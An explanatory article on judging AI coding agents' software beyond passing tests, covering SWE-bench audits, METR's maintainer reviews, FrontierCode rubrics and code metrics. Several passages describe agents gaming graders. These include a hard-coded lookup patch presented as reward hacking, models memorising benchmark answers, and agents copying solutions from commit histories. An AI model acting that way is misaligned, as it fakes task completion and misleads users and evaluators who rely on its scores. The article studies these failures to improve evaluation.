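# Measuring the quality of software written by AI agents beyond passing unit tests

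## What does passing the tests show, and what does it leave out?

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and works through a programming task with little or no supervision. Researchers and AI companies mostly rate these agents by whether their code passes a set of tests. Tests run quickly, cost little, and apply the same standard to all code. But each test checks a program in only one case, and a program that people depend on has to work in many others and usually has to be changed later. Software engineers call this larger set of properties quality. It is harder to measure than whether tests pass, and the methods for measuring it, some decades old and some new, differ a good deal in what they can establish.

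### How a benchmark scores an agent

A typical benchmark task gives the agent a repository, which contains a software project's files and the record of past changes to them, and an issue, which is a written bug report or feature request. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, describes how the group runs these tasks. The agent takes one action, such as a command that searches the files for a function name, reads the output, and then chooses the next action. Epoch AI provides a tool for running commands and two for editing files, limits how much text the agent may read and write, and blocks network access. It also deletes every change recorded after the issue appeared, because those changes include the human solution. When the agent stops, the difference between the original files and the edited ones is its patch. Epoch AI then runs unit tests, which are short programs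 that each call some part of the code and check the result.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) devised the scoring scheme behind this in *SWE-bench*. They gathered about 90,000 pull requests (patches submitted for review) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests, and were approved by a maintainer, who decides which patches enter the project. Then they ran the tests with and without the human fix, and kept only the pull requests where at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

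Each task has two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and must pass on the patched code. The pass-to-pass tests pass on the original code and must still pass on the patched code, so they catch regressions, which are changes that break existing behaviour. Jimenez and colleagues report a median of 51 pass-to-pass tests per task. The fail-to-pass tests are held-out tests, meaning the agent can't see them while it works, but many of the pass-to-pass tests are already in the repository, where the agent can read and run them.

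A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. The headline number, the resolve rate, is the share of tasks resolved. Tasks average about 120 tests, and a patch that fails just one of them scores zero, the same as an empty patch. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of tasks. The codebases averaged 438,000 lines, and the accepted human solution, or reference patch, changed about 33 of them.

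### A small example

A much smaller task is enough to show what such a score can hide. Suppose a project needs a function that turns text such as "1h30m" into a number of seconds. The agent gets a one-sentence description and three tests, which in this case it can read:

```python
assert parse_duration("1h30m") == 5400
assert parse_duration("45m") == 2700
assert parse_duration("2h") == 7200
```

This patch passes all three:

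```python
def parse_duration(text):
    return {"1h30m": 5400, "45m": 2700, "2h": 7200}[text]
```

The function looks the text up in a table of the three expected answers instead of computing the result, so it crashes on any other text, such as "90m". This kind of shortcut is called special-casing, and researchers often call shortcuts of all kinds reward hacking. A single held-out test on "90m" would expose the special-casing.

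Coverage would not. Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run when its tests run, and branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes, such as the true and the false side of an `if`, that the tests exercise. The lookup version has 100% line coverage, since it has a single line of work and every test runs it. Coverage records only that a line ran. Whether a wrong result would make the test fail depends on the test's assertions, as Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, point out. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), a practitioner's account of building a web application with agents, contains a real instance. One file had 100% statement coverage and no unit tests of its own, because a large end-to-end test happened to run through it. A mutation-testing tool, which makes small deliberate changes to code and reruns the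 tests, found 13 changes that no test caught. (Whether coverage still predicts fault detection across many programs is a separate, empirical matter.)

An honest attempt at the task might scan the text for numbers followed by a unit:

```python
import re

def parse_duration(text):
    total = 0
    for number, unit in re.findall(r"(\d+)([hm])", text):
        total += int(number) * {"h": 3600, "m": 60}[unit]
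    return total
```

This passes the three tests and gives the right answer for "90m". It also gives 0 for an empty string and 300 for "-5m", because the scan skips whatever it does not match, the minus sign included. Inputs like these, at or beyond the boundary of what the function expects, are edge cases. A more careful author puts a check in front of the loop:

```python
    if not re.fullmatch(r"(\d+[hm])+", text):
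        return None
```

The parser now returns a distinct result for malformed text, but suppose that every other parser in this codebase raises a `ValueError`, Python's standard error for an unacceptable value. Code written to handle that error will not run. Code that adds the returned value to a start time will crash at the addition instead of in the parser, which makes the cause harder to find. A maintainer would probably send the patch back, although no test failed.

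A fourth version raises the proper error:

```python
def parse_duration(text):
    if re.fullmatch(r"\d+h\d+m", text):
        hours, minutes = text[:-1].split("h")
        return int(hours) * 3600 + int(minutes) * 60
    if re.fullmatch(r"\d+h", text):
        return int(text[:-1]) * 3600
    if re.fullmatch(r"\d+m", text):
        return int(text[:-1]) * 60
    raise ValueError(f"invalid duration: {text!r}")
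```

The function handles every input mentioned so far correctly, but it has a separate branch for each combination of units. Adding days as a third unit would increase the number of branches from three to seven (2³ − 1), and most programmers would rather rewrite the function. The scanning version would need one more entry in the table of units and one more letter in the pattern.

| | Lookup version | Scanning version | `None` version | Branching version |
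|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three tests | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| "90m" | crashes | 5400 | 5400 | 5400 |
| "" | crashes | 0 | `None` | `ValueError` |
| "-5m" | crashes | 300 | `None` | `ValueError` |
| Lines the tests never run | none | none | one | one |
| Work to add days | rewrite | two small edits | three small edits | rewrite |

The coverage row ranks the versions in the wrong order. The two versions that detect bad input score lower than the lookup table because each contains a line for handling bad input that the three tests never run.

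### Criteria beyond the tests

All four versions would count as resolved. Wu and colleagues call such patches "plausible", meaning they pass a particular test suite, and reserve "correct" for code that meets the requirement across its whole range of use. That distinction covers the faults in the lookup version and in the scanning version's edge cases. It is less useful for the other two, whose faults lie partly in how well they fit the surrounding code and how easily they can be changed later.

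Software quality therefore involves several criteria. Absence of shortcuts means that the code does the task rather than merely satisfying the grader. Handling of edge cases means that the code deals correctly with inputs such as an empty string or a minus sign. Consistency means that equivalent inputs get matching results and that repeated runs agree. The lookup version fails this criterion because it returns a number for only one of "90m" and "1h30m", which are the same length of time, and crashes on the other. Maintainability is how easily and safely people, or later agents, can understand, change and extend the code. Acceptability to maintainers is the overall judgement of the people responsible for the project, which can differ widely from the test results. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half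 of the agent patches that passed. The criteria overlap; returning `None`, for example, is both a mishandled edge case and a reason for a maintainer to object.

The international standard ISO/IEC 25010 (2023) provides an official vocabulary for much of this, dividing the quality of a software product into nine characteristics. Functional suitability, the one that tests come closest to measuring, is the capability to provide functions that meet the "stated and implied needs of intended users". The three tests state some of these needs. The need to handle "90m" is implied, and the lookup version fails to meet it. Edge cases fall partly under functional correctness, a subdivision of functional suitability, and partly under reliability, which arc42, a reference site for software architects, lists with subdivisions such as faultlessness and fault tolerance. Consistency also belongs mostly under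 reliability. Maintainability is a separate characteristic, which arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010* summarises as how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify the product. The standard has no entry for acceptability, which is a judgment based on several characteristics, or for shortcuts, which would count as unsuitable functions.

Studies of generated code measure some aspects of quality less often than others. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviewed 24 empirical studies and found that 18 measured correctness, 12 measured maintainability, and 7 measured reliability or consistency. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code, and only 70 of them measured any aspect of quality other than the one the technique targeted. Kadam also leaves reliability out of the review's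 categories of quality, reasoning that researchers can rarely measure it on tasks confined to one function or one repository. These omissions matter because correctness scores can miss other differences in quality. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) ran static analysis tools over 65,663 programs from 73 models and found systematic differences between models that correctness scores did not capture, most clearly in maintainability.

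### Two ways for a grader to be wrong

A test suite can give the wrong result even for the behavior it is meant to check. A grader, which decides whether a finished patch passes or fails, can make two kinds of error: accepting wrong code and rejecting correct code. The three duration tests make the first error when they accept the lookup version. They would make the second if one of them required the exact error message "bad duration", which the task never mentioned. The branching version would then fail because it raises the right error with different wording.

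The two errors can cancel in a total while spoiling the individual verdicts. Let *a* be the share of an agent's patches that are truly correct, α the probability that the grader passes a wrong patch, and β the probability that it fails a correct one. The expected score is

*a*(1 − β) + (1 − *a*)α.

With *a* = 0.5 and both error rates at 0.2, the score is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. This equals the true share of correct patches, but one in five of the passing patches is wrong. That might not matter to someone comparing agents, but it should matter to someone about to install one of the patches.

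*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which used real tasks, also found a failure rate of about one in five. It used language models to write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, a vetted set of 500 SWE-bench tasks. The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The top agent's resolve rate fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and it dropped to fifth place.

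One of their cases comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The code had to send a database password to another program through a channel that accepts only text. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches that didn't convert the password to text passed. Those patches fail when the password is a number. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a similar gap in Django's tests, which check the output of `escape()` but never exercise `urlize()`, a downstream function that processes web addresses. A fix that neglects `urlize()` therefore still passes.

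The 19.78% figure depends on the new tests being correct. Yu and colleagues included a step to loosen any test that had become tied to the reference patch, but Wu and colleagues warn that added tests can reject valid alternatives while also exposing missed faults. Some of the 2,184 patches may therefore have been wrongly rejected.

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

Tests can also reject correct solutions, as the history of SWE-bench Verified shows. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 to repair the original benchmark, in which some tests rejected correct fixes. Three experienced engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Scores on the set were the standard figure in announcements of new models for about eighteen months, until OpenAI stopped reporting them in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives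 two reasons: tests that reject correct solutions, and contamination, meaning that the tasks or their solutions had appeared in models' training data.

OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description did not specify. For example, one task from the code-checking tool pylint is to add type information to diagrams. Its test file imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails before any checks run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not mention. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but the tests cover all three bugs fixed in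 the human pull request. The remaining 5.1% of audited tasks had other flaws.

Those percentages describe only the hard end of the benchmark. OpenAI found about 82 flawed tasks, which is at least 16% of the full 500, since it did not audit the other 362. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the error rate at 5–10%. METR's results suggest a smaller problem. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that the grader had failed, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. The METR and OpenAI results conflict less than they seem to, because METR counted patches that a bad test had wrongly failed, whereas OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a valid solution, and chose tasks that a strong model kept failing. For the same reason, 59.4% should not be read as the share of failures that are undeserved.

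To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. Each model could reproduce the reference patch or word-for-word details of the description for some tasks. There was also evidence of memorisation in an ordinary attempt at a Django task, whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, so hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

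Scores had risen slowly from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's announcement, and they kept rising afterward. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.00%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.40% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.20% on the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard run by Vals AI, a benchmarking company, which was last updated on September 1, 2026. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated.

The top score is hard to reconcile with the audit. A model at 97% fails 15 of the 500 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones, which OpenAI's reviewers thought extremely difficult or impossible to pass as written. The reviewers may have been too pessimistic, since a strong model can often guess the name a project would choose, or the model may have remembered the answers. OpenAI's evidence makes memory a serious candidate, but a resolve rate cannot distinguish between these explanations, and under either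 one the last fifteen points do not measure better software.

SWE-bench Pro, the harder successor that OpenAI had recommended, had the same problem. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Agents investigating under human supervision identified 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers identified 249. Both found tasks where correct patches failed and tasks where incorrect ones passed. They disagreed most about tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Such tests are easy to overlook because a wrongly accepted patch, unlike a wrongly rejected one, leaves no failure for someone to investigate.

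OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied their solutions from the projects' commit histories.

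## Would a project's maintainers accept the code?

A more direct check is to ask the people who run a project whether they would merge agents' patches into its main codebase. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has tried two versions of this, first with its own staff as reviewers and then with maintainers. Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent called Devin, has tried to turn maintainers' judgement into written criteria that software can apply to any number of patches.

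### METR's first review

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, tested an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the Python testing tool hypothesis. Human maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each one. The agent did not see the human authors' tests, and 38% of its attempts passed them (±19 percentage points). METR staff then read 15 of the patches and looked for five kinds of failure: wrong or missing core functionality, inadequate tests, inadequate documentation, formatting or typing errors, and other quality problems such as verbose or brittle code. A patch with any one of these could not be merged as it stood.

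None of the 15 patches was mergeable. Four passed the human authors' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Of these four, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing errors, two had other quality problems, and one got the core functionality wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish one of the four, about a third of the time the original authors had spent on the average issue.

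One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji in half. The agent's version checks the types of all three arguments, which the human version doesn't do. It also has a branch for a character count of zero that can never run, because the code computes the count as one more than the length of a list. Neither addition changes the result for valid input, so tests on such input won't fail because of them, but a reader has to work out why they are there.

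The evidence is thin because METR's staff did the reviewing, both projects have unusually high standards, and only four patches passed the tests. But apart from faults in core functionality, the failures were about as common in those four patches as in the ones that didn't pass. If that holds more widely, a higher resolve rate is little evidence of better documentation, tests or style.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

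For its March 2026 study, METR recruited four maintainers, who decide what gets merged into their projects. Two worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the patches and failed the other 31, which METR used to check for wrongful rejections. The patches came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

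The maintainers worked on GitHub, in a private copy of each project restored to its state at the time of the issue. They did not know whether a person or an agent had written a patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how much progress the patch made towards being mergeable.

The review differed from an ordinary one in two ways. The projects' automatic checks could not run on such old code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, because it had not instructed the agents to write any. This second request made the standard more lenient. In the first study, missing tests alone would have been enough to fail all four passing patches.

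Maintainers do not always agree with one another, or with their own earlier decisions. To measure this, METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had all merged years before. The maintainers accepted 68%. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to mergeable, so most of the rejected ones were close to being accepted.

METR adjusted each agent's score by dividing the share of its patches that maintainers accepted by the 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's patches, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68 = 50%. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as a rejection and compared the adjusted scores with the benchmark's scores. The benchmark's scores were higher by 24.2 percentage points on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

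Those two gaps are enough to recover the averages behind them. Let *g* be the share of patches that passed the tests and *m* the share that maintainers accepted. Then

*g* − *m* = 34.9 and *g* − *m*/0.68 = 24.2,

which gives *m* ≈ 23% and *g* ≈ 58%. So maintainers accepted about four in ten of the agent patches that had passed, compared with about seven in ten of the human ones. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a little under 60%, which is why METR describes roughly half of the passing patches as unmergeable even after the adjustment.

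Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers reject good agent patches as often as they rejected the human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch by mistake. If they sometimes do, the adjustment makes the agents look better than they are. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The usual formula for a proportion gives a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 81%, which METR did not account for. Across that range, the adjusted gap would still be about 16 to 30 points.

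### Why maintainers rejected patches, and whether the gap is growing

Maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons. Some patches did not fix the issue, some fixed it but broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only the third reason concerns quality in the narrow sense. The first two are functional faults that the tests missed, so part of METR's gap comes from grading errors.

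The reasons patches fell short varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed them but fell short on code quality alone, so the acceptance rate barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

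METR also asked whether the gap is widening. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference is not significant at the conventional 5% level. It also depends heavily on the data used. It falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis includes only models that led the field at release, and it reverses on scikit-learn alone. Five models are too few to establish whether the gap is widening.

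METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The human patches also had an advantage, because they had already been revised this way and a maintainer might have recognised some of them. The 24 points therefore measure how far a first draft falls short of a finished contribution, which matters to someone who plans to merge agents' work unread. For a team that reviews everything, the time it takes to get from draft to merge matters more, and METR suggests measuring it in a future study.

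### Written criteria in place of a reviewer

The newest model in METR's sample, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. Repeating the study for every new model would take more time than maintainers are likely to give. For some newer benchmarks, experts therefore write down in advance what an acceptable patch looks like.

Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel AI, has two scores. A "basic solve" ignores taste, while a "tasteful solve" also counts a taste judge's score and the design preferences in each task's criteria. In the July results, reported in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026), GPT-5.5 led on basic solves with 56.8% to Claude Fable 5's 46.5%, but Fable 5 led on tasteful solves with 29.1% to GPT-5.5's 15.9%. GPT-5.5's result resembles METR's finding about GPT-5, an earlier model from the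 same company.

Cognition's FrontierCode goes furthest in this direction. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, released in June, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task, or at least 6,000 hours in total. The instructions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, because the agent is supposed to infer the rest from the codebase, as a human contributor would.

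Each task has a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that fails them. Blockers include correctness but can also cover speed or the size of the change. The others are non-blockers, such as readability, which affect the score without deciding the outcome. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets:

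score = 0 if any blocker fails, otherwise Σ*wᵢxᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*,

where *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i*, and *xᵢ* is 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if not. Cognition runs each model five times per task and averages. Five runs that score 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0 and 0 have a pass rate of 60% and a mean score of 54%.

In practice, models lose nearly all their marks on blockers. The technology blog Digital Applied (2026) reports pass rates and scores for the 50 hardest tasks, taken from the technical document that Anthropic published with Fable 5. Fable 5 had a pass rate of 30.2% and a score of 29.3%, and Claude Opus 4.8 had 14.5% and 13.4%. Runs that cleared the blockers thus earned on average 97% and 92% of the available marks, respectively. The headline score is close to a second all-or-nothing pass rate with a longer list of conditions, and it does not show whether a model failed on correctness or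 on design.

### How the criteria work

FrontierCode uses ordinary held-out tests for behaviour and runs each project's own build and style checks. The other methods are less familiar.

One method checks the agent's tests by running them on the original, unfixed code, where they must fail. For example, the scanning version of the duration parser in the previous section returned 300 for "-5m". An agent that fixes this fault should add a test on "-5m", which fails on the old code. A test on "45m" would pass both before and after the fix, so it gives no evidence that the fix works. The method suits bug fixes better than new features, because any test that calls a newly added function fails on the old code, however little it checks.

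Limits on scope catch patches that change too much. A task can restrict which files the agent may touch, how many lines it may change, or which function it must stay inside, with a language model checking the last of these.

Cognition also adapts its tests to the solution, because a fixed test suite would reject correct patches over details such as function names when the instructions are open-ended. A tool called mutagent uses a language model to edit the tests, or the code around them, to match the names and wording the agent chose, and then runs the adapted tests as usual. This reduces wrongful rejections, but a careless edit could make a test less strict.

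Cognition uses an LLM judge to assess readability, design and adherence to conventions. The judge is a language model that grades the patch against a written instruction, and the patch meets the criterion if the score reaches a set threshold.

A task from jsonschema, a C++ project, illustrates what a maintainer's criterion can add. The agent has to create a helper called `LOG_WARNING()` that prints the prefix "warning:" and sends the message to `stderr`, the output channel for errors and warnings. It then has to use the helper for every warning in the codebase. Some warnings run over several lines, and the maintainer wants the whole message to go through the helper:

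```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is risky.\n"
              << "Use it only for old files.\n";
```

Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the helper and wrote the rest directly to `stderr`, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is risky.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it only for old files.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so a test of the output can't distinguish them. If someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first version would still work, but the second would put one line in the file and leave the other on the screen.

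Lu and colleagues made this criterion a blocker, so Opus 4.8's patch scored zero. The maintainer has a good reason to want the change, and the instruction to use the helper for every warning arguably covers it. But a reviewer could ask for the change in one comment, and the agent could probably make it in a minute. METR's maintainers could record that a patch was 90% of the way there, whereas FrontierCode gives such a patch the same score as an empty one.

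### Trying to fool the rubric

Written criteria can have loopholes, so Cognition has each task's author act as a lazy or hostile programmer and try to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference patch, to check that the rubric accepts it. Devin then searches for more loopholes. Next, the author writes four solutions of varying quality, and the rubric has to spread their scores between 0 and 100%. A team leader and a Cognition researcher review every task, and the researchers solve a random sample themselves to check that the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

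The main evidence that this works is an 81% reduction in errors, but Lu and colleagues describe it in two ways. Twice they say that the rate of false positives (wrong patches accepted) is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. Later they say that all misclassifications, which include correct patches rejected, are reduced by 81% compared with "other leading benchmarks". Both claims could be true only if wrongful rejections also fell by about 81%, or by coincidence. The narrower claim is the safer reading because it appears twice and names the benchmark. Even so, it is a relative figure, and OpenAI has since stopped recommending SWE-bench Pro.

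### Version 2.0 and thoroughness

Cognition has revised the benchmark twice. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the first revision changed the rules on internet use. Agents may use the internet for legitimate purposes, but a run scores zero if the agent consulted a source that contains the solution.

The second revision, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), made the tasks harder. They come from 55% more repositories and include security fixes and performance work. Compared with version 1.1, the reference patches change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. There are also 43% more blocking criteria.

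Many of the added requirements concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting conditions that the instructions do not state but that a capable agent could infer from them and the codebase. For example, if the issue describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, a thorough agent finds and fixes both. The Django patch from the previous section, which corrected `escape()` but not `urlize()`, would fail such a requirement.

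Thoroughness criteria also rely on unstated requirements, which OpenAI objected to in SWE-bench Verified, so they need a clear limit. The limit is whether a contributor could have known about the requirement. A contributor can search a codebase for other copies of a bug but can't deduce that a hidden test will import a function named `get_annotation`. Many cases fall in between, where the score depends on what the rubric's writer considers obvious.

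The stricter standard may also exceed what maintainers ask for. In 80% of the 2.0 tasks, the reference patch differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in version 1.0. Some of the differences may come only from combining several pull requests into one task, but Cognition reports that its audits often found mishandled edge cases in the projects' own code, and in one instance a security vulnerability. The projects had considered the original changes good enough to merge, which fits METR's finding that maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches their projects had already accepted.

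| Version and task set | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 50 hardest tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% |
| 1.0, 50 hardest tasks | Claude Fable 5 | 29.3% |
| 1.0, 100 hardest tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% |
| 1.0, 100 hardest tasks | Claude Fable 5 | 46.3% |
| 1.1, 100 hardest tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% |
| 2.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
| 2.0 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% |

Only rows from the same set of tasks are comparable. The rise from 13.4% to 49.1% between June and November 2026 spans two different sets, so it does not measure five months of progress. The same Opus 5.5 model scored nine points lower on version 2.0 than on version 1.1. The number of blockers alone can have a large effect. An agent with an independent 95% chance of clearing each blocker would clear all of them 60% of the time if there were ten, but only 49% of the time if there were fourteen.

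*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives the latest figure and also lists GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%. Fable 5.2 ran at its second-highest effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, while Carbon ran at a medium one. At its maximum setting, Fable 5.2 scored lower than it did one step below, and it cost $44.70 per task, against $6.72 at its "High" setting. Cognition reports each model at its best setting, which slightly favours models that offer more settings, because the best of several noisy averages tends to be too high.

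### How far the scores can be trusted

Verdicts are more repeatable with a rubric than with a panel of reviewers, but the rubric fixes one view in advance. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of patches that their own projects had merged, so another maintainer of the same project might well have chosen different blockers. METR could not measure how often two maintainers would agree on a patch, because it divided the scikit-learn patches between the two reviewers. Standards also vary between projects. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn and 23.3 for Sphinx, and a small internal tool might not need the documentation that stdlib-js requires. FrontierCode deals with this by letting each maintainer define what is mergeable in that project, so its average score combines many local standards.

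Lu and colleagues assert that maintainers would approve any patch that meets their criteria. They could test this as METR did, by giving maintainers a mix of passing and failing patches without the scores and checking whether the maintainers' verdicts match them, but they report no such trial. They also give no score for human contributors working from the same short instructions. Without a human baseline like METR's 68%, nobody can tell whether 49.1% is close to what a competent newcomer to these projects would score or far below it.

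Outsiders cannot easily fill these gaps, because Cognition keeps the tasks private. It has good reason to, since publishing them would risk contamination, but other researchers therefore can't audit the rubrics as OpenAI audited the older benchmarks. Epoch AI lists FrontierCode results, but it copies them from Cognition's leaderboard and so does not confirm them independently.

Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results. In September it released its own model, SWE-2. Its announcement, *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), opens with the model's score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 at 64% less cost. Further down, it reports that SWE-2 scored 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4, an outside benchmark, while Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%.

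That is a reason to be wary of the company's marketing, but there is little sign that the benchmark favours SWE-2. Cognition built SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, and if it had tuned the model to its own grading, the gain over Kimi K3 should be largest on FrontierCode. The gain was 5.8 points on both FrontierCode 1.1 and Terminal-Bench 4, and 6.2 on FrontierCode 2.0. Among the eight models for which Cognition published scores on both versions of FrontierCode, SWE-2 fell from third on 1.1 to sixth on 2.0.

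## Can maintainability be read off the code itself?

Maintainers' verdicts and written criteria both take a lot of expert time. Static metrics take much less. A program computes them from source code without running it, and they work on any codebase. Examples are a function's length and its number of branches. Programmers have used static metrics since the 1970s to estimate how hard code will be to understand and change. Researchers now use them to study whether code gets worse as agents keep adding to it.

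### The usual metrics

Cyclomatic complexity (CC), which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a function. Picture the function as a graph in which each node is a stretch of code without branches and each edge is a possible step from one stretch to another. With *N* nodes and *E* edges,

CC = *E* − *N* + 2.

The control-flow graph of an `if` without an `else` has three nodes (the condition, the body, and whatever follows) and three edges, so its cyclomatic complexity (CC) is 2. Most tools count decision points such as `if`, `for` and `while` and add one, without building the graph.

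Cognitive complexity is a newer metric that also takes account of nesting, because a reader has to keep every enclosing condition in mind. Leaving aside some special cases, it is

Σ(1 + *dᵢ*),

where the sum runs over all branches and loops, and *dᵢ* is the number of other branches and loops around the *i*-th one. Three `if` statements in a row have a cognitive complexity of 3. Three nested inside one another have 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, although the cyclomatic complexity is 4 in both cases.

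The lookup, scanning, `None` and branching versions of the duration parser have cyclomatic complexities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and cognitive complexities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The scanning version is easier to extend than the branching version, and its scores on both metrics are lower, as they should be. But the lookup table has the lowest, and therefore best, scores of the four, because code that only returns stored answers needs no branches.

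Halstead volume measures size in symbols instead of lines. If a piece of code contains *n* operators and operands in total, of which η are distinct, then

*V* = *n* log₂ η.

The statement `total = hours * 60 + minutes` has three operators and four operands, all different, so *V* = 7 × log₂ 7 ≈ 19.7.

Duplication is the share of lines that belong to a clone, a passage that repeats another. Clone detectors usually compare the structure of the code, so they detect copies even when the variables have different names, but they ignore very short passages.

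The Maintainability Index combines several of these numbers into one score from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Radon, a common analysis tool for Python, uses the formula

MI = max(0, 100 × (171 − 5.2 ln *V* − 0.23*G* − 16.2 ln *L* + 50 sin √(2.4*C*)) / 171),

where *V* is the Halstead volume of a file, *G* its total cyclomatic complexity, *L* its number of lines, and *C* its percentage of comment lines, converted to radians. The length term has by far the largest effect. Doubling *L* costs 6.6 points by itself, while one more decision point costs 0.13. Comments raise the score, up to a point, whether or not they help anyone.

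### Code that agents keep extending

A single patch is usually too small to change such numbers much. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) therefore has agents build programs from scratch and extend them repeatedly. It has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent gets a specification and an empty folder. At each later one, it gets new requirements and the code it wrote before, but no record of its earlier reasoning. Nobody replaces its code with a clean human version between checkpoints, so a poor early decision stays until the agent repairs it.

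In one problem, an agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version must find exact text and text patterns in Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that spreads Python-specific logic through the first version will have to rework it for the second version and again for the fifth.

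The specifications describe only what the program must output for a given command or web request, and the agent decides how to organize the code into files and functions. They include examples, but the agent never sees the tests. A strict solve requires passing every test for the current checkpoint and all earlier ones. An isolated solve requires passing only the current checkpoint's tests, and a core solve requires only the behaviour that the specification explicitly states or shows.

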